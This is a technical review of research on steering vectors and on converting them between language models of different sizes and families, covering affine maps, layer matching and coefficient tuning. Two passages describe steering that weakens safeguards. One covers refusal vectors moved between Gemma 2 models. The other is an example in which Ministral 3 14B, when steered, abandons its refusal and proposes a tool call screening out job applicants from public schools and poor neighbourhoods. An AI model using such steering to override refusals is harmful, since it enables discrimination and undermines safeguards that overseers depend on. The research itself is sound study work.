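In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) moved vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to the base models. The vectors were meant to produce formats that a program can check, such as lowercase text, valid JSON or answers in German.

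To make each vector, they took requests with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between the activations at the last prompt token. They rescaled the result to length 1, which gives a direction u, and added it at one layer and every token. The coefficient adapts to the activation h:

h' = h + (z̄ − h · u) u

Here z̄ is the average value of h · u on prompts that contain the instruction. The formula moves the activation h along u until h · u equals z̄, so h doesn't change if h · u already equals z̄.

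Vectors from the tuned models made both base models follow the formats more often, whether or not the prompt also stated the instruction. In the 2B model, these vectors worked better than the base model's own in both cases, an advantage Stolfo and colleagues report only for that model. They also moved a vector for conciseness from the tuned 9B model to the base one, and larger coefficients gave shorter answers.

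A likely reason for the 2B result is that an activation recorded while a model ignores an instruction contains less information about following it. Stolfo and colleagues mention this weakness of their method, and it should affect base models most. The same explanation fits Davidson and colleagues' function vectors, which also steered most base models better when they came from tuned models. In the 2B result, the vectors may also have differed in strength, because the formula sets a different coefficient for each direction.

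### Why similarity and usefulness can differ

Cosine similarity compares two vectors with each other, while the effect of steering depends on what the recipient does with a vector. For a small coefficient, the change in the recipient's score is approximately

change in score ≈ α (g · v)

where g is the direction in the recipient's activations that raises the score fastest. The cosine similarity between the donor's vector and the recipient's own doesn't involve g at all.

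Suppose there are three coordinates and only the first affects the behaviour, so g = (1, 0, 0).

| Recipient's own vector | Donor's vector | Cosine similarity | Effect of own vector per unit of length | Effect of donor's vector per unit of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the vectors are nearly identical because they share a large component that has no effect on the output, yet the donor's vector doesn't steer the model. In the second, the vectors are quite different, but the donor's vector works twice as well because more of its length lies in the useful direction. Something like the second row could explain the result in Gemma 2 2B.

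Similarity between vectors still carries some information. Sinii and colleagues trained extra vectors for maths at layers 14 and 15, each constrained to be orthogonal to the earlier ones. None performed as well as the first, and accuracy fell with each new vector. They contrast this with a 2024 forum post by Jacob and Turner, who found more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that made a model write code. The number of directions that work seems to depend on the behaviour or the model.

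### Swapping maths vectors within three groups of models

Sinii and colleagues also ran the fullest comparison of donor and recipient models. They used their reinforcement-learning method to train a vector at every layer of each model, then inserted one model's whole set of vectors into another model of the same size. Of the three groups of models, two each contained a Qwen2.5 base model, its instruction-tuned version and a version specialised for maths. The third contained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

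They express each result as a share of what the recipient gains from its own vectors:

normalised gain = (score with donor's vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none)

A normalised gain of 1 means the donor's vectors work as well as the recipient's own, 0 means they have no effect, and a negative value means they lower the score. For example, the 1.5B base model averages 0.5 on six maths tests without vectors, 22.7 with its own vectors and 9.0 with the instruction-tuned model's, so its normalised gain is (9.0 − 0.5) / (22.7 − 0.5), or 0.38.

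| Recipient | Score with no vectors | Score with own vectors | Gain, base donor | Gain, instruct donor | Gain, maths donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 0.5 | 22.7 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruct | 13.4 | 23.8 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, maths | 11.3 | 34.1 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 12.0 | 36.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 35.8 | 38.9 | 0.55 | 1 | −0.34 |
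| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 14.3 | 42.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.9 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.28 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 3.3 | 21.8 | 0.74 | 1 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 transfers produce a gain, but most achieve well under half the gain from the recipient's own vectors. The exception, −0.34, is a loss of only 1 point, or about a third of the 3 points that the 7B instruction-tuned model gains from its own vectors.

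In all three groups, the base model's vectors seem to work better in the instruction-tuned model than the reverse, which is the opposite of what the Gemma 2 result might suggest. Part of this pattern comes from the normalisation. In two of the groups, base models have more to gain from their own vectors, so the same number of points is a smaller share of that gain. In raw points, moving vectors from base to instruct adds 9.8 in the 1.5B models, 1.7 in the 7B models and 13.7 in the Llama models, while moving them from instruct to base adds 8.5, 8.7 and 2.3, so the order reverses in the 7B pair. The 7B base model's score without vectors also has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, and a change of that size would put its normalised gain of 0.36 anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.48.

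Some of the gains may have little to do with maths. Sinii and colleagues sampled tokens at random in these tests, which hurts accuracy, and their vectors also make the model's choices less random. The 7B maths model scores 14.3 under random sampling. Adding the base model's vectors raises this to 23.4, while always picking the most probable token, without the vectors, raises it to 24.8. Changing the sampling method would therefore have helped at least as much as the transfer.

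Whether vectors transfer can depend on the prompt format. For the Llama rows in the table, both models used the same template. When Sinii and colleagues instead trained and tested the instruction-tuned model with a template designed for Qwen's maths models, its own vectors raised its score from 11.8 to 26.1, but the base model's vectors left it at 11.7. The base model's score stayed at 0.9 with the instruction-tuned model's vectors. The models' weights and coordinates were the same as before, so the vectors must have depended on the template as well as the model.

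All of these vectors were trained, and one set covers every layer, so CAA vectors may transfer better or worse. Cao, Zhang and colleagues had earlier moved trained vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat to other Llama 2 fine-tunes, including Vicuna, in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024).

### Converting a vector for a model of another size

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates in its residual stream and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a program can't add a vector from one to the other. The usual solution is to learn a conversion from examples. The experimenter runs the same text through both models and records the activations at the same tokens, at one chosen layer in each. Let h_S be an activation in the source model (the donor) and h_T the matching one in the target model (the recipient). The experimenter then finds the matrix W and the constant vector b that make

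Σ ‖W h_S + b − h_T‖²

as small as possible. A conversion of this form, a matrix plus a constant, is called an affine map. The constant, or offset, is needed because the two models' activations have different averages.

A steering vector, however, is a difference between activations. If v = h₁ − h₂, converting both activations and subtracting gives

(W h₁ + b) − (W h₂ + b) = W(h₁ − h₂) = Wv

If a matrix W plus an offset maps the source model's activations to the target model's, the right vector for the target model is Wv, where v is the source model's steering vector. The offset cancels because, as *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) notes, a direction has no origin.

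If the offset b stays in, a vector and its opposite can end up steering the same way. Suppose W turns (x, y) into (x, 2y, x + y) and b = (5, 5, 5). The vector (2, 0) should become (2, 0, 2), and its opposite should become (−2, 0, −2). With the offset added, they become (7, 5, 7) and (3, 5, 3), which both push every coordinate up.

Whatever data it is fitted on, a matrix that converts vectors from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model can only produce vectors within a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions, while the 9B model's activations have 3,584. If the larger model represents a behaviour partly outside that subspace, no converted vector can reproduce that part.

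### Gemma 2 2B and 9B

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested affine maps between the activations of the two Gemma 2 models. They argue that such maps should exist because models trained on similar data with the same tokenizer learn overlapping sets of features. They fitted the maps between layers at similar relative depths, using ten million tokens of text for the base models and mixing in chat data for the tuned models.

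One test used refusal vectors made from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts. The vectors were converted between smaller and larger models, and GPT-4.1 judged the steered replies. In both directions, a converted vector had the same effect as the recipient model's own vector. Each point on the curves averages only 15 replies, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Bello and colleagues ran a broader test on Tan and colleagues' multiple-choice datasets. They steered the 9B model with its own vector and with the converted one, and correlated the two sets of logit differences at each coefficient. The correlations were high for most tasks. But both runs use the same model and questions, so a question with a high logit difference before steering will tend to have a high one in both runs. The correlation could therefore be high even if neither vector had much effect. Correlating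 the changes that each vector causes would be a better test.

Their formula also adds the offset to every converted vector. If the experiments did the same, part of each vector's effect came from the offset, which is unrelated to the behaviour. Steering with a random vector converted by the same map would show how large that part is.

In another test, Bello and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features for capital letters, dogs and French. A map fitted directly from feature strengths to the 9B model's activations produced better steering than one fitted between the two models' activations. When steered with the dog vector, the model continued a passage about confusion by introducing a dog-catcher and a puppy in training.

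Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues, working independently in 2025, reported mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map instead.

### A map made from the vocabulary

Lee and colleagues fitted a map from one model to another without running any text through either. Each model's final matrix has one row per token, so if two models share a tokenizer, their rows can be paired by token. Lee and colleagues sampled 100,000 tokens, used least squares to fit a matrix that maps one model's rows to the other's, and applied that matrix to steering vectors.

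They used it to steer Llama 3 8B with CAA vectors from the 1B and 3B models, for the same seven behaviours as in the original CAA experiment. In most cases, the probability of the matching answer followed a curve similar to that for the 8B model's own vector. They also transferred toxicity-reducing vectors between four sizes of GPT-2, and most transfers reduced toxicity about as much as the recipient's own vector. They used a coefficient of 4 for GPT-2-XL and 20 for the three smaller models.

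A map for the output vocabulary surprisingly also works on vectors from middle layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that part of an added vector remains in the residual stream until the final matrix. The converted vectors also promote sensible words. In the 8B model, the words closest to the reverse of the layer-26 vector for immediate reward are all forms of "wait". After conversion to the 3B model, the closest words still include "Wait" and "waiting".

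The method should work only where the two vocabularies have a similar geometry. Correlations between token similarities were high across sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3 but low across sizes of Gemma 2. Lee and colleagues didn't find out why, and they tested steering only on GPT-2 and Llama 3. Bello and colleagues did move vectors between Gemma 2 models, so a map fitted on activations may still work when the vocabularies' geometries differ.

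### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) makes the largest jump in size, moving a vector from Qwen3 1.7B to models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. These models reason in writing before they answer, and they often write "Wait" and check a result that was already right. The vector makes these checks less likely, so it succeeds if the model solves a problem in fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

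Vitenko made the vector with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models that describes an activation in words and rebuilds the activation from the description. Vitenko chose 35 points in one solution, each just before the model expressed doubt, and edited the description at each point to state that the solution would continue. The vector is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions, after rescaling each activation to length 1.

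A program added the vector only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, from the 256th token onwards, at about 70% of each model's depth. The coefficient is a relative strength. For the larger models, Vitenko fitted a map on paired activations, dropped its offset and rescaled the converted vector. The table compares each model with and without steering on 400 questions from the MATH dataset and 128 harder competition problems.

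| Qwen3 model | Layer | Relative strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH | Tokens saved, competition | Accuracy change, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | 14.1% | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 points | 11.1% | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 points | 11.6% | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 points | 22.5% | −5.6 points |

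The vector transfers. Random vectors sent through the same maps made the answers longer in all three larger models, so neither the map nor the size of the intervention explains the savings. The 30B and 235B models are mixtures of experts, a design that Gilg and colleagues suspected responds less to a single vector. But a relative strength of 1.5 is very high, and the 235B model may withstand it only because the vector is not applied to most tokens.

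Vitenko tried several steering strengths in each larger model, kept those that met limits on lost accuracy and overlong answers, and chose the one whose saving came closest to the 1.7B model's. Because this procedure was designed to make the savings similar, their similarity across sizes doesn't show that the models are equally easy to steer. The chosen strengths are more informative, and they don't rise steadily with size.

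It is harder to tell how much the vector loses in conversion, because Vitenko didn't build an autoencoder for the larger models and so had no vector of the same kind to compare it with. A second vector, made from the average difference between activations before ordinary paragraphs and before paragraphs starting with "Wait", allows that comparison in the 8B model. It saved 26.7% of tokens when made in the 8B model and 22.0%, about four-fifths as much, when made in the 1.7B model and converted.

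A map between models can evidently lose much of the variation in activations and still preserve most of one direction's effect. When Vitenko converted the 8B model's activations to the 1.7B model's coordinates and back, the reconstruction explained only 58% of the variation in the originals. For the 30B model, the figure was 69%.

The larger models answered 98% to 99% of the MATH questions correctly without steering, so they had little room to improve, and few questions were hard enough to need the checks that steering removed. On the competition problems, steering lowered accuracy at every model size. The 1.7B model lost the most even though its vector needed no conversion, so the loss comes mainly from the steering itself. A higher strength can also make a model get stuck repeating itself. At a strength of 2 instead of 1.5, the 235B model reached the token limit in 39% of its attempts.

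### Matching layers, tokenizers and coefficients

Converting a vector between models requires a matrix and a choice of layer in each model. Vitenko used layers at the same relative depth. A small sweep in the 8B model suggests that the exact choice mattered little there, since layers 22 to 30 of 36 gave similar results, though the effect at layer 18 was too weak.

Bonás and colleagues instead chose the layer separately for each model, using a probe that predicts harmful tool calls. For Llama 3.1, this paired layer 26 of 32 in the 8B model with layer 78 of 80 in the 70B model, and for Ministral 3, layer 21 of 34 in the 8B model with layer 20 of 40 in the 14B model. They fitted the maps only on harmless requests and report successful transfers to models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, Ministral 3 14B refused to screen out job applicants from public schools and poor neighbourhoods.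 With either its own vector or the 8B model's converted vector added, it proposed a tool call to do so.

A layer in one model may have no single matching layer in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to predict each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of another. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, early layers mostly matched early ones and late layers late ones, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers. The predictions got worse when each target layer could draw on only one source layer. Matching layers by relative depth is therefore a reasonable approximation. Small mismatches are less harmful when a vector still works a few layers away from where it was made, as the layer-13 vector did in Llama 2.

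Sudakov and colleagues also paired models from different families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), unlike the other transfers between sizes. Different families usually have different tokenizers, so the fifth token in one model may cover different text from the fifth token in another, and token-by-token pairs no longer line up. Bello and colleagues consider this a major obstacle. Sudakov and colleagues avoided most of it by pairing only the activations at the last token of each prompt. They report that steering interventions transferred better with their map than with the alternatives, but none of their models has more than 8 billion parameters. Their map is nonlinear because the mixture of layers depends on the prompt, so the cancellation that turns a vector v into Wv no longer holds, and the program has to convert activations while the model runs.

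Whichever map they use, experimenters still have to tune the coefficient in the recipient. A least-squares map can change a vector's length, and even if the result is rescaled to length 1, they still have to measure how strongly the recipient responds to it. Vitenko needed twice the relative strength in the 235B model as in the 30B one, and Bonás and colleagues also chose the strength separately for each recipient. Using a smaller donor can save the work of making a vector in a large model, but experimenters still have to run the large model to fit the map and find the usable range of coefficients.
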